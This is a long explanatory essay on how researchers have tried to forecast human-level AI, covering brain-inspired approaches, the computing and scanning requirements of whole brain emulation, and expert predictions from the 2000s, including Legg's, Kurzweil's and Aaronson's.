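Demis Hassabis, a former video game designer, was also at the Gatsby Unit. He presented his approach at a conference in San Francisco in August 2010, the year he founded DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), an interview from two days before the talk, he says it would be "crazy to ignore the brain." He was interested in the brain's algorithms, not in the neurons and chemicals that carry them out. The brain works under constraints that silicon doesn't have, so he thought engineers might implement the same algorithm quite differently. He estimated that building AGI by simulating neurons in detail was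 at least 50 years away.

Hassabis also said that machine learning had no good way to get from perception to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is. He planned to study how the brain does this, using methods that ranged from brain scans to recordings of single cells, and then build the algorithms into an AGI system. The example he wanted to follow was HMAX, a vision program by Tomaso Poggio of MIT, which he considered the state of the art. Like the visual cortex, HMAX alternates between detecting features and ignoring small changes in their position. Two years later, a neural network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its layered structure was similar to that of HMAX, but its designers trained all the layers on labeled photographs with a method that did not come from the brain.

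### Birds and aircraft

Yudkowsky thought that copying the brain would always be the hardest way to build a mind. In the 2008 discussion of Schank's essay, he asked whether anyone could name a system that people had reverse-engineered by duplicating its smallest parts, without understanding how the larger ones worked. He argued that by the time engineers make progress on such a problem, they understand it well enough not to solve it exactly as humans do. He added that many early flying machines had feathers and a beak but couldn't fly.

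Peter Voss, who ran a company trying to build AGI, made a similar criticism of Kurzweil. He thought reverse engineering the brain could take many decades, because computers are badly suited to the job. He preferred to ask what problem an intelligent system has to solve, and then solve it with the tools available.

These are good objections to copying neurons without understanding them, but Legg and Hassabis wanted to understand the brain's methods too. Yudkowsky granted that the more people model a system, the more they understand it in the abstract. The remaining dispute is whether engineers will find the principles sooner by studying brains or by studying the problem directly.

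People on both sides cite the history of flight. In *Roadmaps to Nanotech and AGI*, Hall describes how engineers learned from birds that the shape of the wing provides lift, flapping provides propulsion, and twisting the wings provides control. They could then separate the three functions and give aircraft fixed wings, propellers and hinged flaps called ailerons. Hall's example is closer to Legg's argument than to Yudkowsky's feathered machines, because the engineers started with birds and kept only the principles.

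The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* adds that the Wright brothers were obsessed with how birds fly and read books on ornithology. It also cites a second difference between the two fields, that aircraft engineers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers do aim for human-level intelligence. This point is weaker than it looks, because a machine can match people without working as they do, as Deep Blue did. Aiming for human-level intelligence is a reason to study what people can do, but not necessarily how their neurons do it.

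The comparison with flight can't settle how much AI researchers should borrow from the brain. Aircraft designers could separate lift from propulsion because they had a theory of each, but AI researchers had no equivalent theory of the cortex. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) recommends using human-like designs where they help, for example in making a system easier for people to interpret, and being open to other designs elsewhere. That seems sensible, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to decide which of the brain's features an intelligent machine needs.

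### What neuroscientists thought in 2008

Many neuroscientists thought their field understood less than Legg believed. The science writer John Horgan interviewed several of them for *The Consciousness Conundrum* (Horgan, 2008), an article about the "singularity," the idea that machines more intelligent than people will soon transform the world. In the article, the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel says that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain produces a conscious mind. Another laureate, Gerald Edelman, says that a brain never responds to the same input with exactly the same signals twice.

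Horgan's most relevant example for AI is the *neural code*, the set of rules by which the firing of neurons represents information. The simplest candidate is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes in a given time matters. In a temporal code, their timing matters too. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, a later version of the article, gives the example of the sequences 010101 and 100011, which mean the same in a rate code but can differ in meaning in a temporal code. In that version, Christof Koch, who studies consciousness, doubts that there is one neural code as simple and universal as the genetic code. He points out that hearing and smell use different codes.

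Wolf Singer of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research was similarly cautious, saying that researchers were "only at the beginning of understanding" how neural processes give rise to higher mental functions (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008, *The Singularity*). Steven Rose of the Open University suspected that the brain does much more computation than its spikes alone account for, because hormones, genes and other processes above and below the level of neurons also compute.

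Most of these doubts concern consciousness, or moving a person's mind into a computer, and an engineer who only wants hints can accept them. Schultz and his colleagues found a clear pattern in dopamine neurons without knowing the brain's full code. They combined many trials, which can reveal regularities even if Edelman is right that no two responses are identical. Koch's and Singer's doubts are more serious for Hawkins. If different regions use different codes and nobody understands how they produce higher functions, it was too early for Hawkins to say that the whole cortex runs one procedure.

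Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* argues that evolution produces complex and mysterious designs by default, even when a simple one would work well enough for people's purposes. On this view, the evidence from Horgan's neuroscientists that the brain is hard to understand doesn't show that intelligence is hard to build.

### What AI has taken from the brain

In the manifesto *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and 25 colleagues argued that AI should borrow more from neuroscience. They called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for investment in research that combines the two fields. The signers included Hawkins and two pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

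Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how much neuroscience has contributed to AI. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report from January 2026, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues describe the two fields as only loosely connected in recent years. Another paper titled *NeuroAI and Beyond*, from April 2026, claims that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience."

The best example is the *convolutional network*, which applies the same small feature detectors across a whole image. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) traces it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of repeating feature detectors in the visual cortex. Neuroscientists found the structure first and engineers then built it into programs, as Legg's argument requires. But Hubel and Wiesel did this work around 1960, half a century before Legg's post.

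The evidence is weaker for *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model determines which earlier words matter most for the next one. Both the April paper and *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* connect it to selective attention in the brain. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced the mechanism in 2014 for machine translation, because existing programs squeezed each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Attention in language models does resemble the brain's at a general level, but that doesn't show that the idea came from neuroscience.

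Citations provide a more systematic but imperfect test. A citation analysis in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, a collection of articles on a neuroscience news site, found that the connection between neuroscience and AI is real and growing, but narrow and centered on tools. One reply is that citations miss the influence of people who moved between the fields and took ideas with them. Hassabis is an obvious example. Another is that the rising number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience shows substantial influence. But the total number of AI papers has grown so much that those inspired by neuroscience could still be a shrinking share.

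*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* says that the flow of new ideas from the brain has diminished as developers have turned to larger computers and more data. An essay in The Transmitter also reports that AI is diverging from neuroscience, and predicts that this will continue. Legg thought neuroscience was progressing quickly, so by his argument its hints should have become more useful over time. His guess about the cortex was more accurate, since the networks that now perceive and use language came mainly from machine learning.

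People who want AI to borrow more from neuroscience answer that current systems still lack things that brains have. According to the April paper, developers train and test leading models mainly through language, whereas animals learn, navigate and make decisions without it. In people, the brain's language network is separate from the systems for other kinds of thought. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* proposes adding actions, parts that combine in a hierarchy, and a memory for particular events. These suggestions may be good, but they are forecasts of what neuroscience could contribute.

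### A simple method still to find?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made the boldest of these forecasts in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He argues that the human brain contains a fairly simple and very powerful learning method that nobody has discovered yet and that large language models lack. In *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he discusses why brain-inspired approaches might be the most plausible route to AGI.

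Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The *learning* system, which includes the cortex, acquires nearly all its content during life. The smaller *steering* system, mainly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies innate drives such as hunger and curiosity, and so determines what the learning system is rewarded for. An engineer would need the learning method and some set of drives, but not the contents of any adult's brain.

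Byrnes's main evidence is that people used this equipment to invent language, science and industry over many generations, starting without books, schools or examples to imitate. Language models, by contrast, learned from what people had already produced. His argument resembles Yudkowsky's argument from skyscrapers and space shuttles, but Byrnes also locates the method in the cortex. Like Hawkins, he thinks much the same procedure runs throughout it.

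Someone might object that researchers would have found such a powerful method by now if it existed. Byrnes answers, much as Yudkowsky did, that people could have said this about any method the year before its discovery.

Another objection is that language models may reach AGI first. They are much stronger evidence against Byrnes now than when he wrote. The April paper lists solving open problems in mathematics among their abilities, which takes more than repeating training text.

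Still, people learn from far less data. A child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and evolution gave them a head start, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in learning methods. Byrnes thinks most of the gap comes from an algorithm in the cortex. If he is right, the cortex offers the most useful hint, even though Legg found it the hardest part of the brain to learn from.

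## Copying the brain as a last resort that limits the wait

The approaches of Legg, Hawkins and Byrnes all required somebody to work out what at least some parts of the brain are for. Supporters of whole brain emulation hoped it would be enough to know how each small part responds to its neighbors, because a computer could then simulate what the parts do together. The copy should be able to do whatever the original person could do, so it would count as AGI even if nobody understood why it was intelligent.

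This made emulation attractive as an upper bound on arrival. Even if the missing ideas took McCarthy's 500 years, AGI would arrive as soon as emulation worked. The argument has five premises:

- A computer can compute everything the brain does that matters for behavior.
- Copying the brain down to some known level of detail is enough, and engineers can ignore anything smaller.
- Scanners can capture a whole brain at that level.
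- Computers can run the result at a useful speed.
- Researchers keep working on the problem, and somebody keeps paying them.

An upper bound requires all five to hold by the same date. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding by 2060, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

The premise about computability is the hardest to test and perhaps the least controversial. Nobody has found the brain doing anything uncomputable, but the only direct test would be a working emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, discuss the worry that the brain is chaotic. Even three neurons can form a system in which tiny differences grow, so a copy would soon drift from the original. They answer that real brains think despite being full of noise, so a copy only has to behave as the original *might* have behaved.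 The copy also doesn't have to be conscious for the argument to work, as long as it acts like the person.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's report, based on a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007, divides copying a brain into three steps. In *scanning*, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. In *translation*, software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, and estimates how strong they are. In *simulation*, a computer uses rules to calculate how each part changes from moment to moment. The copy also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but these take far less computing than the brain.

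According to the roadmap, engineers copying a brain need some theory to know which data to collect and to tell whether the copy is working. They do not need to know why a particular arrangement of neurons produces intelligence, just as a technician copying a chip does not need to know what program it will run.

How small the parts have to be depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, meaning that large-scale behavior does not depend on the details at smaller scales. A physicist can predict the light from a laser without following every atom. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep affecting large ones, so the small ones can't be ignored. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain is like the turbulent fluid at every useful scale.

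For each level of detail, they estimated the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time and the earliest year when $1 million would buy it. They projected the year from two trends: computing power per dollar was growing tenfold about every four years for supercomputers and about every six for ordinary computers.

| What the program keeps track of | Operations per second | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
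|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spikes of single neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Also small molecules, such as neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Also amounts of each protein | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Also states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Also locations of protein complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 |
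| Every molecule | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

The figure for voltages and currents assumes 10^15 small compartments, 1,000 operations for each compartment at each time step, and 10,000 steps a second. For spikes, the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, ten operations for each connection at each step, and 1,000 steps a second, which gives 10^19 operations a second, not 10^18. Correcting this apparent slip would delay the dates in that row by about four or six years.

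In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought the right level of detail for copying a brain was somewhere from spikes to small molecules. The computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million across that range, which on the slower trend moves the date from 2042 to 2087. Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates of the brain's speed differed by a factor of only about a thousand.

Actual prices have been between those implied by the two trends. In 2025, enough graphics cards to perform 10^18 operations per second cost about $19 million. The supercomputer trend implied that this speed would cost $1 million by 2019, while the slower trend implied a price of about $450 million in 2025. Enough cards for 10^22 operations per second would cost about $190 billion.

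Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if simulating the brain's voltages and currents is enough. A project with $1 billion for computers could reach that level of detail by 2049, even on the slower hardware trend. But their table gives only the earliest dates at which money could buy the hardware. An upper bound on the wait also requires the latest date by which scanning brains and translating the scans into models will work. They thought the parts of this work specific to emulation were the hardest to forecast, because few people worked on them and no large market paid for them.

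### Blue Brain and the simulated cat

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Switzerland, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build pieces of mammalian brain in software. Its first target was a column of cortex with about 10,000 realistically branched neurons and 100 million synapses. The simulation ran on an IBM supercomputer with 8,000 processors. According to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Markram promised in a 2009 lecture a simulation of a human brain within ten years.

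Later that year, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM presented a simulation with about 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of a cat's cortex. It won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that a few days later Markram sent an open letter calling the paper a hoax.

Markram objected that IBM had used "point neurons," which have no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current into and out of a cell. In The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009), he calls their mathematics "the simplest possible equation you can imagine to simulate a neuron." Modha had already said that the simulation was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain.

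IBM could simulate so many more neurons because its neurons were much simpler. By the roadmap's figures, a simple spiking neuron takes about 13 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, take 1,200, and dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies this by 1,000 to 10,000. A computer that can run a billion simple neurons could therefore run only about 1,000 to 10,000 detailed ones, about as many as in Blue Brain's column.

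Markram was right that a large number of neurons doesn't make a brain. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich had already simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, on 27 processors. Simulating one second took 50 days. The computer could not store that many connections, so it regenerated each one when needed, and nobody could have loaded a particular person's connections into the program.

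But Blue Brain did not have a real brain's wiring either. Its software placed connections where the branches of neurons came close together, then removed enough to match measured densities. By 2024 its model of rat cortex had 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) cite the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's criticism that such a model is realistic only in a statistical sense. They add that different settings of a model can produce similar activity, so a good match with recordings does not show that the model works the way the tissue does.

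The European Union adopted Markram's goal in the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest the next year, and Markram lost control of the project soon afterward. It ended in 2023, leaving brain atlases and shared software but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. The two projects' failure to meet Markram's date is poor evidence against emulation, since neither had scanned a brain to copy.

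### Does the genome limit the brain's complexity?

In August 2010 Kurzweil argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, or about 800 million bytes at two bits per pair. Much of it is repetitive, so he thought it would compress to about 50 million bytes, and that about half of this described the brain. He compared those 25 million bytes to a million lines of computer code.

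PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, replied on his blog that the genome is not a program for a brain. Genes specify proteins, and a brain forms through the interactions of proteins, cells and surroundings as an embryo grows, so nobody could work out the result by reading the genes. Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to do that, and meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain's design can contain before the brain starts learning.

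This narrower claim is mostly right, since evolution had few other places to store a design. But the genome is short partly because living cells read it. An engineer without cells would have to simulate them or find some other short description of the same design, and knowing that a short description exists doesn't make it easy to find, so Myers was right that the engineering is difficult.

The argument helps people like Hawkins and Byrnes, who hope the cortex uses a fairly simple learning method, much more than it helps anyone who wants to copy an adult's brain. An adult's brain also contains what the person has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a copy at the level of spikes would take 8,000 terabytes of storage, about ten million times the size of the uncompressed genome.

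### Why a worm is a hard test

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or *connectome*, after about fifteen years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. An ordinary computer can easily run a network this small. If a wiring diagram and a standard model of the neuron were enough to emulate the worm, someone would probably have done it decades ago.

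OpenWorm, a volunteer project that started in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its neurons send signals to its body but receive none back, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as a critical limitation. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm has signals going both ways, and it moves toward an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons. Its designers adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so even this model was not simply copied from a scan.

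One obstacle is that the diagram shows where neurons touch but not how strongly they affect each other. The neurons are so small that researchers have measured only a few of them electrically, and many neurons use graded signals instead of spikes. Another obstacle is the worm's more than 300 neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can travel outside the synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on neurons with light, measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes neuropeptides.

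Researchers would also have to choose which worm to copy. White's group combined images from several animals, and later studies found that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much these differences matter.

Some researchers have instead tried to learn the worm's dynamics from recordings. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict about 20 to 30 time steps ahead, or up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from how quickly errors shrank with more data, that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

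Defenders of emulation can point out that the worm is unusual, since mammals rely more on spikes, which are easier to model, and that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. These are reasonable excuses, but the worm is still strong evidence that a map of the connections is not enough. Sandberg and Bostrom had seen signs of the problem themselves. Some synapses are "silent," meaning they do not normally respond to signals, but they look just like working ones under an electron microscope.

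### The fly and the mouse

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A complete diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire diagram into a working model with over 127,000 neurons. They used predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only number they had left to adjust was the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that activating sugar-sensing neurons would make a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then predicted what other neurons do in feeding and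 grooming, and 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies.

This is the best evidence so far that engineers can leave out a lot of detail. Shiu's neurons are point neurons of the kind that Markram ridiculed, but they have a real brain's wiring. But the result covers only a few well-studied reflexes. The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no body and cannot learn. The upper bound requires a copy that can learn. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a human copy whose synapses never changed would be like a severely confused patient who can't form new memories.

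The largest map of a mouse's brain, which the MICrONS consortium published in 2025, covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex. That tissue contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses but is about 0.2% of the brain. Before slicing it, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. With structure and activity from the same animal, modelers can test whether they can predict activity from structure, which they will have to do for larger brains. Light scatters too much in brain tissue for anyone to record all of a mouse's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this limit to last for the foreseeable future.

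Computing power is less of an obstacle. By their estimate, simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 10^14 operations per second, which a single modern chip can manage. It also takes one or two terabytes of memory, several times more than the chip has. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. Wenlian Lu and colleagues have simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. But they drew the connections at random, using probabilities estimated from brain scans that can't show single neurons. Like Izhikevich's network, theirs shows that computers can simulate a network of this size, at least with simple neurons, but it doesn't show how much detail a simulation needs.

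### What would a human scan take?

Electron microscopes now routinely show single synapses, which meets the resolution set at the 2007 workshop, but the volume of a whole brain is still a problem. The largest human sample imaged at this resolution is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of a brain. It produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, correcting the tracing for a whole human brain would take about 150 million person-years. Scanning the brain within a decade would require around 30,000 electron microscopes.

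Progress toward copying the brain has come largely from narrow AI, which has greatly reduced the labor of tracing neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million, and correcting the tracing another $7 to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, for volumes of a cubic millimeter, newer programs make so few errors that correction costs about as much as imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total falls to around half a billion dollars.

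Funding is less certain. A $33 million project led by Harvard to map ten cubic millimeters of mouse brain seems to have lost its US government funding in 2025, though the work continued. A project to scan a human brain would be thousands of times larger. Governments and companies would have to believe it would work, and the obvious way to convince them is to emulate a smaller animal first. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), faithful emulation of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, may be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

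The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as a question of "when, not if," and probably a few decades away. That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's date of before mid-century, but it only estimates when emulation will probably work and doesn't set a latest date. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of detail as unresolved, 17 years after the roadmap. Until someone scans an animal, runs the copy, and finds that it behaves and learns like the original, nobody can say which row of the 2008 table applies, and the dates in those rows are decades apart.

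## How researchers of the 2000s dated human-level AI

Shane Legg had predicted for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In December 2009, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he tried to put numbers on his uncertainty. His most likely year was still about 2025, but his mean was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the average. His 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, skeptics would deny it.

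If he split the remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he was 95% sure that AGI would arrive by 2036, which is very confident given that nobody knew how to build it.

### Shulman's challenge

In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman, who studied the long-term risks of AI, objected to Legg's confidence without arguing that 2025 was too early. He asked whether most people as clever as Legg and as knowledgeable about AI and neuroscience would give similar dates. It seemed that they wouldn't, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before he could be 90% confident.

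Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it to design AGI, and thought about the growth of computing power. The ones he asked gave roughly the same dates as he did. He admitted there was probably a selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who studies all these subjects. This seriously weakens his answer, since people who already expect AGI soon have the most reason to study them.

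Shulman then named a counterexample, Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew a lot about both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He discounted Tenenbaum's view because it came from cognitive science, which he found shaky and speculative, though he admitted he hadn't read much of it.

A made-up example shows how much Legg needed this reply. Suppose he thinks there is a 90% chance that human-level AI will arrive between 2018 and 2036, and an equally well-informed colleague thinks the chance is 20%. If Legg trusts both views equally, his probability should fall to 55%. To stay above 85%, he can give his colleague's view a weight of at most about 7%.

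Many of Legg's colleagues would not have discounted cognitive science so heavily. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 people chose the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI. Cognitive science came first, with 48%, and artificial neural networks came fourth, with 40%. Neural networks have since contributed far more than cognitive science, so Legg may have been right about which field to watch, but in 2009 he had not justified his confidence.

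### Kurzweil's dates and the bet with Kapor

Ray Kurzweil predicted a machine that could pass the Turing test by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He chose 2045 because he expected the computing hardware produced by then to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, objects that nothing in particular has to happen at that level. The figure might make sense as an upper bound, but the machines he expected in the early 2030s should already have transformed the world.

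AI Impacts also notes that he used the hardware made in a given period, although his argument was about the total in existence. This mistake matters less, because if production doubles every year, the total is about twice the latest year's output, and correcting it moves the date by only about a year.

The 2029 date is much easier to check, because Kurzweil bet on it. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that none would. He doubted that a machine without a body or the experience of a human life could keep up the impersonation. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity.

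*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for the bet, the first that the Long Now Foundation agreed to administer. The judges spend two hours with the computer and with each human volunteer, communicating only by text. This is much harder for a machine than the few-minute chats that people often call Turing tests.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the 524 people who have answered *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) now collectively give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. But the bet is about imitating a person in conversation, and a machine could do that without being able to do everything else people can.

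### Aaronson's centuries

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, read Kurzweil's book and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), he gave five reasons for not spending his life on the singularity. Some had little to do with dates, such as that other people were already thinking about it.

His main reason was that nobody knew how to answer even the much easier questions that had to be answered first. He compared hard problems to mountains in fog. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the best of their predecessors could say nothing useful about how far away the proof was.

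He also drew on his own experience of AI research, including programming robots to play soccer at Cornell. He had seen exciting progress, but he thought a field could be succeeding without being on track to reach its final goal within our lifetimes. If forced to guess, he would say human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia," though he allowed for surprises.

The comparison with mountains is a good argument against Legg's narrow range, but it doesn't support an estimate of centuries, because climbers in fog can't tell that the top is far away either. Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments, as he had to Schank's pessimism. He added that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still did five years before.

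Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady work, and essentially none that had taken millennia. He also thought the guess fitted badly with another of Aaronson's five reasons, that people who pursue a very distant goal will probably discover it was the wrong one. If so, "many more centuries" is a strange prediction for human-level AI in particular.

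### How firm is an upper bound?

Some people hoped to avoid guessing about ideas by relying on whole brain emulation. How much this helps depends on how likely each step is and how the steps are related. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose someone thinks that by 2050 there is a 90% chance that computers will be fast enough, a 60% chance that scanners will capture a whole brain in enough detail, and a 50% chance that engineers will be able to turn the scan into a working model. If these chances are independent, the chance of an emulation by 2050 is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%.

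They probably aren't independent, because a government that pays for the scanning is likely to pay for the modeling too. Suppose there is an even chance of generous funding. With it, scanning has a 90% chance of success and modeling 80%. Without it, they have 30% and 20%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but the chance of an emulation rises:

½ × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 35%

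However closely the steps are related, the chance can't exceed 50%, because there is no emulation without a working model.

If we add machine learning as another route, with a 40% chance of producing AGI by 2050, AGI fails to arrive only if both routes fail. If everything is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.73 × 0.6 = 56%. The table shows the results when funding links some of the parts. In the last row, machine learning has a 60% chance with generous funding and a 20% chance without it.

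| Routes | What depends on the same funding | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation only | Nothing | 27% |
| Emulation only | Scanning and modeling | 35% |
| Emulation or machine learning | Nothing | 56% |
| Emulation or machine learning | Scanning and modeling | 61% |
| Emulation or machine learning | Scanning, modeling and machine learning | 55% |

A shared cause helps when every step has to succeed, because the steps tend to succeed together, but it hurts when only one route has to succeed, because the routes tend to fail together. For example, a war or a long depression could stop both routes.

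None of these figures is high enough for a firm bound. Someone who gives emulation a 35% chance would have to give an independent second route an 85% chance to be 90% sure of AGI by 2050. Emulation would then add only five percentage points. A later year makes the bound firmer but less useful. If the chances by 2100 are 99%, 95% and 90%, emulation alone has an 85% chance.

### AI@50

An individual's forecast may reflect the forecaster more than the field, so it helps to look at groups of researchers. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 for the fiftieth anniversary of its 1956 workshop. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, reports the views of the five original participants who came. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would not reach human level by then, and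 Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match human imagination. Ray Solomonoff expected really smart machines fairly soon. Minsky gave no date and complained that too few students were pursuing their own ideas.

Kurzweil told the same audience that people could be confident of a machine passing the Turing test within 25 years, and many disagreed. The organizers polled the audience with wireless voting devices and gave the results to Müller and Bostrom, who published three of the questions. The table combines some of the answers.

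| Earliest date | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | We understand the brain's mental steps well enough to simulate thought | We understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 25 years | 7% | 28% | 25% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 21% | 14% |
| Number of votes | 123 | 89 | 110 |

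Nearly half of the voters thought that within fifty years people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought, but only 19% thought that machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then. Some may have expected a long delay between understanding the brain and building such a machine. But "every aspect" is also very demanding, and AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that some people took it to include consciousness.

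Muehlhauser also suspected that many of the voters were students, which is plausible because DARPA had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdocs to attend. The poll therefore shows that a mixed audience at an academic AI conference was pessimistic about a demanding goal, but it is a poor guide to when experienced researchers expected machines to do most human work.

### The magazine and the panel

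In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published the special issue on the singularity for which Zorpette and Horgan wrote skeptical articles. Two other contributors made predictions about 2030, though for somewhat different events. Rodney Brooks strongly suspected that AGI would not arrive before then, while the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge repeated his 1993 claim that he would be surprised if the singularity had *not* happened by then.

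Brooks thought AGI needed fundamental breakthroughs. He wanted a machine that could recognize objects like a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old, and understand people like an eight-year-old. He thought this might take 10 years or 100. Vinge was more confident, partly because he thought greater-than-human intelligence might also come from linking people to computers, from improving the brain biologically, or from the internet and the networks of small processors built into everyday objects.

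For Zorpette and Horgan's special issue, the magazine also asked ten well-known technologists and scientists for their opinions. Only three expected the singularity within 70 years. Douglas Hofstadter, who modeled mental processes on computers, doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. Gordon Moore was also skeptical, but said he didn't know why.

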